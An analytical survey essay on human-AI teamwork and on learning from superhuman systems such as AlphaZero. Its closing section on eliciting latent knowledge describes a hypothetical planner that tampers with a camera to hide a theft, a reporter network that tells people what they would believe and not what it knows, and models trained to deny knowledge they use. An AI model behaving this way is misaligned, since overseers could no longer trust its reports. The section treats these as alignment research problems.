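To test the idea, the researchers built a game in which online workers decide whether boxes are defective. An AI called Marvin suggests an answer, which at first is right 80% of the time. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The worker can also ask for a guaranteed correct answer, which earns nothing. The true answers are random, so workers can't learn to judge the boxes themselves. But they can learn when Marvin is wrong, because its errors follow a rule, such as being wrong about every box that is both blue and square.

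Accepting everything earns nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A worker who knows the error boundary accepts only the right answers and earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per box. After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%. If the update only removes errors, the worker's old rule still earns 3.2 cents, and 3.4 once the worker notices the improvement. Suppose instead that all the remaining errors move to boxes the worker trusts. Out of 100 boxes, the worker accepts 80, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong, and earns

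(65 × 4 − 15 × 16) / 100 = 0.2 cents per box.

Workers whose AI received an update that introduced new errors did worse than workers whose AI stayed at 80% accuracy. An update that introduced no new errors improved workers' results. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to workers having to relearn when the AI makes mistakes.

The pay-offs made this outcome likely. For someone who knows both boundaries, the better Marvin is worth an extra 0.2 cents per box, but one wrongly accepted answer costs 16 cents. Making up for that mistake takes 80 boxes, and only 75 were left. The experiment shows that an update can hurt a team for a while when errors are expensive. Over a longer period, or with cheaper errors, the team could still earn more with the more accurate system.

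Ordinary retraining does produce updates of this kind. Bansal and colleagues define an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Researchers trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger data set improved every model, but compatibility between the old and new versions ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates multiply the training data by 25, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with almost no loss of accuracy and then with larger losses.

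*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users. It tests the method on data sets, so it extends the training method but does not replicate the finding about workers.

### The same score from a partner nobody likes

Marvin's mistakes were obvious as soon as the worker saw the reward, but a Hanabi player often can't tell whether a partner's odd hint was a mistake. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the learned Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

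In the experiment, 29 people, most of them experienced players, played three games with each partner without knowing which was which. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in score between the partners (p = 0.71). Players improved from the first set of games to the second, whichever partner came first. With only 87 games per partner, the study could have missed a small difference.

The players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including trust and how well they understood their partner. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports that all 29 preferred it. One player called SmartBot "dumb but workable", and another said the learned agent's bad play had given them a headache. Moves that looked illogical damaged trust most, particularly when they had no immediate visible benefit. Self-described experts gave up on the learned agent more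 often, possibly because they had firmer expectations about what a hint should mean.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) was a larger follow-up by the same researchers. Each of its 241 participants played four games with one program and four with another, drawn from a pool of eight, and rated both as teammates. Although participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, the correlation between score and teamwork rating was only 0.35. Without a program that played at random, which almost anyone would dislike, the correlation fell to 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

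The true connection is probably somewhat stronger than the measured one, because only the last three games with each partner counted, and the luck of the cards affects a three-game average enough to weaken any correlation with it. Even so, given this study, it is hard to argue that people will like whichever partner helps them win.

Players gave much lower ratings to agents that more often discarded a card when the agent's own information showed it was playable. A rise of one percentage point in the rate of these discards went with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point scale, although a comparison of so few agents can't establish that the discards caused the drop. Players also had a button for marking questionable moves. When they clicked it after the AI played a card, 43% of the clicks were for cards that the AI's information showed could not be played. The other 57% were for moves without that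 obvious fault. Some of these may have been bad for other reasons, and some may have been good moves that the player didn't understand.

In 2021, players clearly preferred SmartBot to the Other-Play agent, but in 2025 the two received comparable ratings. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes its result as support for the earlier one. The 2021 participants had compared the two programs directly, and many were experienced players, either of which could explain their clearer preference. Dislike of the Other-Play agent therefore seems less universal than the 2021 study suggests.

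Some of the highest ratings in 2025 went to agents trained by *off-belief learning*, so people don't dislike learned partners as such. In its simplest form, such an agent acts only on what the cards and hints establish, and reads no hidden meaning into its partner's choices. Each more advanced version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. The method keeps private conventions from developing, but its most advanced version still averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself.

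Players' liking for a partner doesn't always match the team's score, because they judge the partner largely by individual moves, while the score combines both partners' moves with luck. An unreadable move may leave the score unchanged and still make the person less willing to rely on the next hint. This hardly matters in a three-game experiment, but at work, someone who has lost confidence in the system will stop using it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) therefore measures the impression of cooperation separately, with questionnaires developed using data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi.

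Believing that a partner is an AI may itself affect a team. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams outperformed teams whose supposed AI member was actually a human expert, but only on difficult tasks. The expert may have acted differently while posing as an AI, so teammates' expectations may not explain the whole difference.

### Choosing roles beside Maia

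The 21 players in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* also knew only that their partner was an AI. The partner was Maia at a rating of 1500, and the players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Before every move in a game of hand and brain, they could choose which of the two roles to take. They changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves.

Many players chose to be the hand when they faced too many options, because letting Maia pick the piece narrowed the choice. This was useful in the opening or when time was short. Players became the brain when they feared a blunder. One wanted to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in" after an early mistake by Maia lost them a knight. Others used their choice to test Maia. One player became the hand in a position with an undefended piece to see whether Maia would pick that piece to move.

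The players' views of Maia varied. A low-rated player assumed it was the stronger partner. Another reasoned that it might see further ahead, and so kept relying on moves there was no time to check. Two players could not reconcile its good moves with its bad ones and concluded that it was choosing to play badly. Maia was only imitating players of its rating, who play some good moves and some terrible ones.

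The team's next move was worse after a change of role, losing an average of 79 centipawns compared with 60 when the player kept the same role. The estimated increase was 29% after adjusting for differences between players. Switching may be distracting, since a player has to think about both the position and who should do what, which one participant called "double thinking". But players may also switch when they are already confused, in which case the confusion would explain both the switch and the bad move. Positions before a switch were not significantly more critical than others. That doesn't rule out confusion, because the same position can be harder for some players than for others.

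Yang, one of the researchers, reported in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* that people switched more often in complex positions. That report covered an earlier stage of the research, with eight players. With 21 players, the evidence no longer supported this finding.

The study doesn't test a superhuman partner. Yang explains that with Stockfish, people would probably have made the engine the brain almost every time, leaving few role choices to study. Maia was much stronger than the weakest participants, but 21 players are too few to analyse the weakest separately. The study also doesn't show how people would divide the work with a partner whose good moves look like blunders.

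### Modelling what the person believes

An agent that predicts only what people usually do overlooks that they are watching it and drawing conclusions from its actions. Yu and colleagues give the example of a fire that two partners can put out only if one fetches an extinguisher and the other a hydrant. The hydrant is closer to the person, so an agent that expects the person to take the closest tool makes a long trip to the extinguisher. If the agent instead expects the person to react to its movements, it can walk towards the hydrant, and the person will see this and go for the extinguisher.

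Yu and colleagues built this reaction into the agent's model of its partner. They first trained a network to predict how people move towards a known goal. It predicted 79% of moves correctly, while the assumption that people take the shortest path predicted only 45%. They then assumed that a person watching the agent expects it to move as people do, and updates a belief about its goal g after each step:

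B(g | steps so far) ∝ λ(g) · Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g).

Here λ(g) is the person's initial belief, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) is the probability of the agent's i-th step if g is its goal. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be a star or a triangle. If people step upwards 60% of the time when heading for the star and 20% of the time when heading for the triangle, one upward step raises the belief in the star from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. A step that is equally likely for both goals leaves the belief unchanged, even if it lies on the shortest path.

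Three hundred people watched recordings of an agent's steps and guessed its goal. They were right only 55% to 60% of the time when the steps had not been chosen to be clear. Their guesses were significantly more accurate when the agent had been trained to choose steps that the belief model could interpret.

In the main experiment, a person and an agent each had to reach a goal without communicating, and they scored only if both goals were the same type. The agent that modelled beliefs as well as behaviour did significantly better with people than each of the other four agents, including the one that modelled behaviour alone (p < 0.0001). In one layout, it first moved upwards, towards its star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to a star. The self-play agent moved downwards without revealing its goal, and only 5 of its 13 partners chose the same type of goal. In another layout, the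 two agents did equally well because both waited for the person to commit first.

Modelling a partner's beliefs could have made the agent perform worse. In simulation, with a partner who drew conclusions from the agent's steps, the belief-modelling agent scored 0.77 and the agent that modelled only behaviour scored 0.66. With a partner who drew no conclusions, the scores were 0.58 and 0.63. If people were a mixture of these two types, modelling beliefs would give the higher average score once about 35% of them drew conclusions from the agent's steps.

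The risk was greater on a smaller grid. With an inattentive simulated partner, the belief-modelling agent scored 0.46 and the other agent scored 0.76. With an attentive partner, the belief-modelling agent scored only 0.05 higher than the other agent. By the same calculation, about 85% of partners would have to be attentive for it to match the other agent on average. It still beat the other agent when 300 real people took part, which suggests that most of them were trying to read its movements.

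A screen can also show an agent's intentions without changing how the agent acts. In the Overcooked interface of *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), arrows show where the AI will probably move next. Both approaches work most easily when the goal is something the person already understands, such as a star or a pot of soup. An upward step can show a partner which of two goals the agent has chosen, but such a cue could not explain the idea behind AlphaZero's queen move to a player who has never considered that plan.

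## Can people learn the ideas behind a superhuman machine's plans?

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, and nobody wrote down the idea behind its queen move. Any ideas it has exist only as patterns of activity in a neural network, so researchers must find them before people can learn them.

### Human concepts inside chess networks

AlphaZero's network already contained many familiar chess ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for more than a hundred human concepts, from having both bishops to king safety. They used *linear probes*, which estimate a concept's value as a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. If the estimates are also accurate for new positions, that layer contains information about the concept.

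The researchers fitted probes to every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's million-step training. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. Piece values affected AlphaZero's forecasts early and settled near the textbook numbers after about 128,000 steps. Mobility and king safety became important later.

The resemblance to human thinking had limits. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activity became more correlated with Stockfish's measure of threats, then less. When the researchers broke the network's activity down into recurring patterns without using human labels, they could not explain most of those in the later layers.

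Some of AlphaZero's preferences look more like accidents of training than knowledge about chess. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the resulting networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favored the other reply almost as strongly. A person who studied only one of these networks could mistake its preference for a discovery.

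*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), a newer study, suggests that a chess network represents human concepts less clearly in its later layers, closer to its choice of move. The network is a transformer, the type behind language models, with 270 million parameters and a rating of about 2750 without searching ahead. The researchers probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares from which a knight is hard to dislodge). The best type of probe was right about 80% to 85% of the time in layers 2 and 5, but typically only 50% to 65% of the time by layer 15. Guessing would give about 50%.

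Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used the fact that a knight has an outpost, it may not need to keep that fact. McGrath and colleagues left open whether AlphaZero's later layers were selecting a move or computing something outside the researchers' list of concepts.

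Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting positions, where the transformer plays closer to amateur level. Probes fitted to ordinary chess were less accurate on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. For the best type of probe, accuracy fell by 4 points for control of the centre and by 11 for knight outposts. The abstract reports a drop of 10–20%, but only four of the paper's 18 comparisons reach 10 points and none reaches 12. The researchers conclude that the transformer relies on memorised patterns. The drop could equally come from the probes, which were fitted only to ordinary positions. The test was also small, with 40 positions per concept.

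### Searching for what only the machine knows

A probe for a human concept can find only M ∩ H, the overlap between machine knowledge M and human knowledge H. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the study that includes the queen move. The researchers set out to find ideas in M − H, which only the machine has, without knowing beforehand what they were, and then to teach them to people.

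They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector v, a list of weights on the neurons of one layer. In any position, AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If a plan lies behind the chosen line, some combination of neurons should be consistently more active along it than along a rejected line. The researchers therefore look for the v that

minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

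Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t steps into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is its activity t steps into a rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping that sum small pushes most weights to zero, which makes the vector *sparse* and leaves out activity irrelevant to the concept.

Suppose a layer had only three neurons. After one step, their activity is (3, 7, 2) in the chosen line and (4, 5, 2) in the rejected one. After two steps, it is (6, 8, 1) and (5, 5, 2). Suppose also that v must separate the lines by at least 1 at each step, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition. The smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which uses only the second neuron. The first neuron is less active in the chosen line at one step and more active at the next, so it isn't a useful sign of the plan. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so many vectors could fit a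 single pair of lines by coincidence. To reduce that risk, the researchers compare the chosen line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points.

The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. Pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates almost equally can be left out, since its choice between them may be arbitrary. This should exclude most choices like the one between the two Ruy Lopez replies.

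To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games, then counted the independent directions in which a layer's activity varied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. AlphaZero's games also produced more directions in layer 23, which helps choose the move, but the gap was smaller. The researchers take the surplus as evidence that M − H is not empty. This evidence is indirect, because AlphaZero's network trained on its own games and may represent that kind of position in more detail.

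### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they represent something people already know or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The difference between two such strong versions is probably something AlphaZero learned late in training.

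They then tested whether another network could learn each concept from AlphaZero, the teacher. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions until its move probabilities were closer to the teacher's, then tested it on others not used in training. For comparison, they trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

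In the paper's plotted results, students that practised on the concept's positions improved much more than the comparison students, even when the test used random positions. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each surviving vector from the main directions found in human games, and again from those found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error regardless of how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

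Both filters have a weakness. The student passes if it agrees with the teacher, and nobody checks whether it wins more games, so a harmless habit of AlphaZero's might also pass. The novelty score compares a concept with the games people have played, which may not show everything they understand.

### The queen move, and a bishop that retreats

The queen move to c1 illustrates one of the surviving concepts. According to Schut and colleagues, regrouping with this move is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king on f8, and capturing on h5 would continue that attack. Regrouping reduces the pressure on the king and takes a long time, which gives Black a chance to reorganise, and it brings a benefit only when White's pieces have crossed to the queenside. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers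 that span the chess board" and warn that any label oversimplifies it. This label would also fit many bad moves, so a student needs examples to learn the concept.

In an example of another concept, one grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero's line puts it on g5 first, where Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has left Black's king vulnerable. A few moves later, White can let Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count means giving up 9 points for 6, and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

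The grandmaster surely knew that a player can provoke a weakness or sacrifice a queen, so they may have missed the plan because they didn't calculate the line, not because they lacked a concept. In a second position for the same concept, the key move is a surprising pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit it may not be clear what the two positions have in common.

### Four world champions take the lessons

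Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the human study. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players got the same set. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They never named or described the concepts to the players.

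| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, although one of them gave nearly half of the extra correct answers. Several found the moves unfamiliar, calling them "something new" or "not natural".

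Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, but the standard error looks too small. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Any set of whole-number changes that fits those counts gives a standard error of at least about 0.3. With an error that large, the result would still be fairly unlikely to be pure luck (p ≈ 0.02 at best), but much less certain than the published figure suggests.

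The bigger weakness is that the researchers describe no control group. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, a player might do better on the next set just by distrusting natural moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with elite players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. But these players had found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson, so a general hint could have helped them considerably. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same test. The researchers had made this comparison with their student networks.

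Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. It makes it plausible that very strong players can learn to find some of AlphaZero's moves from a handful of examples, but it doesn't show that they could play on well afterwards. A grandmaster might put the bishop on g5, score a point, and then mishandle the queen sacrifice that justifies the move. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary players. The researchers chose world champions because they expected only people at the frontier of human knowledge could absorb such ideas, and they suggest that others may need different teaching.

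### What players learned from Go programs and engine analysis

Evidence from larger groups of players is less controlled. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing AlphaGo's moves did not lead professional Go players to change their strategy. Their decisions improved only later, once open-source programs gave them some insight into how a program reasons. This seems at odds with 2017 reports of professionals copying AlphaGo's openings, but both can be true if players copied individual moves without making better decisions overall.

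The paper treats the delay as evidence for explainable AI, but the improvement could come as much from unlimited practice as from insight into the program's reasoning. An open-source Go program shows candidate moves, estimated winning chances and likely continuations for any position a player enters, including positions from the player's own games, but it doesn't explain them in words.

The improvement could also come from memory. Openings repeat from game to game, so professionals can memorize the replies a program recommends. A player who recalls the first 20 moves this way can make better decisions on those moves without understanding anything new. To separate memory from understanding, researchers would have to grade only the moves played after a game has left known sequences. The grandmasters' puzzles come closer to such a test because the final set was new to the players, but only four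 grandmasters took part, and they had one session of teaching.

Chess players have had engine analysis for much longer. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied how 52,000 of them used it on a large online platform. Players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on failures was associated with better later performance and feedback on successes with worse. Stronger players asked for feedback more often.

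People who choose to analyse their defeats may differ from others in ways that matter more than the analysis does. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a closely related study of Lichess, focuses on this self-selection. After making every decision in a game alone, a Lichess player can replay the game and get Stockfish's assessment of each move.

### Help on demand during the game

A chess-training experiment avoided the self-selection problem by assigning learners to groups at random. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited more than 200 students through chess clubs and had them train for three months, as Knowledge at Wharton reports. The students played against an engine adjusted to their level. In both groups, the software gave automatic tips at critical positions. In *Research platform overview*, Poulidis calls these "alert tips", which suggests that they drew attention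 to the position without giving away the move. Students in one group could also request help whenever they liked, including a "move reveal" that showed the best move.

The group with only automatic tips improved by 64%, and the group with help on demand improved by 30%. The difference remained when the researchers retested the students weeks after training ended.

According to INSEAD Knowledge, the students who could get help on demand learned less than half as much as the others. If both groups started at the same level and the percentages are relative to it, the students with help on demand finished about 21% below the others (1.30 against 1.64 times the starting level). Knowledge at Wharton's account doesn't define the performance measure, so the gap is hard to convert into rating points.

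The students asked for little help at first, but by the end they requested a reveal every three or four moves. At that rate, the engine would supply 10 to 13 of a student's moves in a 40-move game. They knew this was bad for them. One said that using the option "won't win me games against humans later on". Strong players overused it too, while students who played chess for its own sake controlled themselves slightly better. Many in the group with help on demand said training had become less enjoyable.

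The researchers blame the loss of *productive struggle*, the effort of working on problems that are hard but within reach. But each revealed move is also a handoff, and a student who can't handle the resulting position has a reason to press the button again, so the handoffs could partly explain the growing number of requests. The researchers could test this by checking whether students requested help sooner after a revealed move than after an equally good move of their own.

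The experiment compares two ways of giving help. Knowledge at Wharton mentions no group that trained without tips, so the 64% gain with automatic tips might have come from practice alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that did include a group without help. Its 75 participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some of them could request AI help at a high or low cost. Those without AI improved by 1.95 correct items per minute, those with high-cost help by 1.66 and those with low-cost help by 1.32. This order would be expected if easy help reduces learning, but even the largest difference was only weakly significant (p < 0.10, one-sided).

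The chess students were learning ordinary good play, not ideas that only a machine had discovered, so their results are weak evidence on whether M − H can be taught. The results are more useful for learning how to practise with a stronger partner. The four grandmasters had to commit to an answer before they saw AlphaZero's, and they then saw a whole continuation, whereas a student who pressed the button saw a single move and might not have tried to solve the position first.

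Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests for help or making students wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before help appears, but their experiment tested neither. A trial could keep the help button but require students to enter their own move before seeing the engine's. If they then learned as much as the students who got only automatic tips, the harm would come from skipping the attempt rather than from seeing the answer.

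## Can a machine explain its plans, or be trained to make plans a person can check?

The four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves without anyone describing the ideas behind them. Most people who work with a machine would rather ask it to explain its plan. A useful explanation depends on what the person already believes, because the plan usually looks odd to them for a particular reason.

### Correcting the person's model

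In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues treat an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the task. They criticise earlier planning programs for justifying plans solely in terms of the programs' own models, which helps only experts who already know those models.

In their method, the machine has a model M_R and the person has a model M_H. The machine's plan π* is the cheapest one in M_R, but the person thinks that another plan would be cheaper. The machine searches for the fewest corrections that turn M_H into a model M̂ in which its plan is the cheapest too:

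minimise |M̂ Δ M_H| subject to C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂).

Here |M̂ Δ M_H| is the number of facts that change, C(π*, M̂) is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The machine may only make corrections that agree with its own model, so it can't persuade the person with a falsehood.

Suppose a navigation system tells a van driver to take the ring road, and the driver expected to take the bridge.

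| Route | Driver's estimate | Machine's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Tunnel | 22 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Ring road | 20 minutes | 24 minutes |

The two models differ in three facts, but the machine needs to mention only one. Once the driver knows that the bridge takes 40 minutes, the ring road looks best at 20. But if the driver later hears on the radio that the ring road takes 24 minutes, the tunnel will look better at 22, and the machine's advice will seem wrong again. If the machine also corrects the driver's estimate for the tunnel, the ring road will still look best whatever else the driver learns from the table. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property *monotonic*.

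They tested their algorithms on standard planning problems, creating each "human" model by deleting parts of the machine's. When the models differed in ten facts, one to three corrections were enough in the block-stacking and rover problems. In the delivery problems, the shortest explanation contained four or all five of the differences. The search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten.

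No people took part, and the method assumes that the machine knows the person's model and that this model is in the same format as its own. If the driver actually thinks the tunnel takes 15 minutes, the machine's remark about the bridge will lead the driver to take the tunnel. Even if the machine has a correct model of the person, there may be several shortest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these more than others, although they are equivalent in theory.

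The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the machine. That is reasonable when there are only three routes to compare, but not in chess, where the person may have no false belief to correct. A player who could plan as well as AlphaZero would have found the queen move without help. For everyone else, the machine would have to explain what follows from facts they already know.

### Do some good moves have no short explanation?

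Some consequences may be too complicated to explain briefly. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision is correct, and that such proofs can be arbitrarily complex. In its example, a chess program explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves.

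The length of that proof depends on how many replies the opponent has. The opponent moves 11 times before the mate. With one legal reply each time, the proof is a single line that anyone can play through. With two replies each time it has 2,048 lines, and with 30 it has about 18 quadrillion.

Complexity theory makes the point more general. For chess generalized to boards of any size, deciding who wins with best play is *EXPTIME-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. If every winning position had a short proof that a reader could check quickly, the problem would be in the class NP. Most theorists believe that no EXPTIME-complete problem is in NP, which would mean that some winning positions on large boards have no short proof.

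This result concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards, while people play on 64 squares. It doesn't show how common such positions are, or whether any occur in ordinary games. In Barthelemy's analysis, positions with similar engine scores varied widely in difficulty, from straightforward ones to ones that demanded near-perfect play.

An explanation can also be useful without being a proof. A beginner told "your rook belongs on the open file" will play better moves on average, even though the advice proves nothing. The complexity argument rules out short, complete proofs in some positions, but short hints that usually work may still exist.

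Researchers have had trouble finding such hints, even in simple positions. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) describes early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. Experts could inspect every branch but struggled to understand the trees because they were so complex. Another project limited each definition to about seven clauses, based on a well-known estimate of human short-term memory.

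Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested short explanations on 100 positions from master games. In each position, one move kept a modest advantage and another lost it. Stockfish played on from both moves, and a language model had to find a rule that was true of the positions reached by the better move and false of those reached by the worse one. The rule also had to be false of positions where a player began with the better move but later lost the advantage. The rule's score was its lowest accuracy across these three groups, each with eight positions that the model hadn't seen.

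When the researchers simply asked for rules, the models often picked out incidental details, such as a black pawn on d6, and the best model averaged 17.3%. The researchers then had each model build a stock of general rules that held more often in winning than in losing positions, and choose from those. The best average rose to 29.6%. If someone who knew the test answers picked the best of the eight models' rules for each position, the average would be 66.0%.

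Those averages are less impressive than they look. A rule that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35% on this score. Roughly 24 rules were available for each position, and the best of 24 coin-tossing rules would average about 60%. Some individual rules are much more convincing. One was true when White had a pawn on the fifth rank or beyond and Black had no bishop or knight in White's half of the board. It scored 87.5%, which a coin-tossing rule would reach about once in 23,000 tries. So some moves in real games seem to have short, useful explanations, but the experiment can't show what share do.

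Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred the new method's 60% of the time, but the margin of error included 50%. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped the players find better moves.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that gives a small language model access to the internal activity of a Leela chess network while it writes. To improve its explanations, QUEEN analyses the positions after its most promising moves, combines the results into one explanation, and trains on that. After seven rounds, its estimated rating was 2697 on the Lichess blitz scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. Its explanations are fluent, but another language model judged their coherence,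 and a coherent explanation can still give the wrong reason for a move.

### Does the explanation report what the machine knows?

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center ask how to train a machine to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

A developer trains a network, the *predictor*, to forecast what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then uses the forecasts to choose actions that should make the results look good. If its task is to guard a diamond, it could tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor may have to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activity.

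The developer therefore trains a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People who watch the recordings supply the training answers. At least two kinds of reporter can learn to give those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents, and a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the recording would believe.

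| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes, if nobody notices |

In the first two cases, both reporters fit the training answers equally well. In the third, the human simulator fits them better, so training favors the wrong reporter. If people overlook ten faked pictures among 1,000 training examples, the human simulator matches all 1,000 of their answers, while the direct translator matches only 990. Leaving out every doubtful example stops the direct translator from being penalized for honest answers, but doesn't give it an advantage over the human simulator.

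The difficulty is greater if the predictor's world model uses terms that match no human concept, as seems to be true of much of AlphaZero's later layers. If one part of the network simply tracked the diamond, a translator could read the diamond's status from that part. With an unfamiliar model, it has to convert the network's whole description of the room into human concepts.

This weakens several proposed solutions. One is to favour the simplest reporter, on the assumption that reading off an answer is simpler than imitating a person. With an alien predictor, translation could be more complicated than imitation. Another is to favour the fastest reporter, since simulating a person takes a lot of computation. But translation may also be slow, and a predictor that forecasts human behaviour may already have done most of the computation needed to simulate a person.

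Better training answers would help, and AI assistants could improve them by helping people spot more of the tampering. But a human simulator can then simulate a person with an assistant, and it will still be wrong wherever that person would be. Another proposal penalises any reporter that would work equally well with other predictors. A human simulator would, because it needs only the predicted picture, which every predictor supplies. It could escape the penalty, though, by reading the picture in a format that only one predictor uses.

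Like the theorem about large chessboards, these counterexamples concern the worst case. Each describes a way a method could fail, but none shows that training usually produces human simulators.

QUEEN has the same two parts, with Leela as the predictor and the language model as the reporter. Its first training questions were about facts, such as which captures are possible, sometimes after up to eight more moves. A program supplied the answers, so imitating human errors would not have helped the reporter. But no program can supply the true reason Leela prefers a move, so Bhaskar and colleagues started with explanations written by a general-purpose language model and filtered out those with illegal moves or mistakes. QUEEN could therefore have learned to write what a sensible commentator would write, regardless of what Leela's network represents.

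Experiments give some grounds for optimism. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which linear probes recovered correct answers from models whose stated answers were wrong. The paper's own method trains a second persona inside the model to reveal the model's knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it, then tested techniques for helping another model guess it. Many of these techniques outperformed simple baselines.

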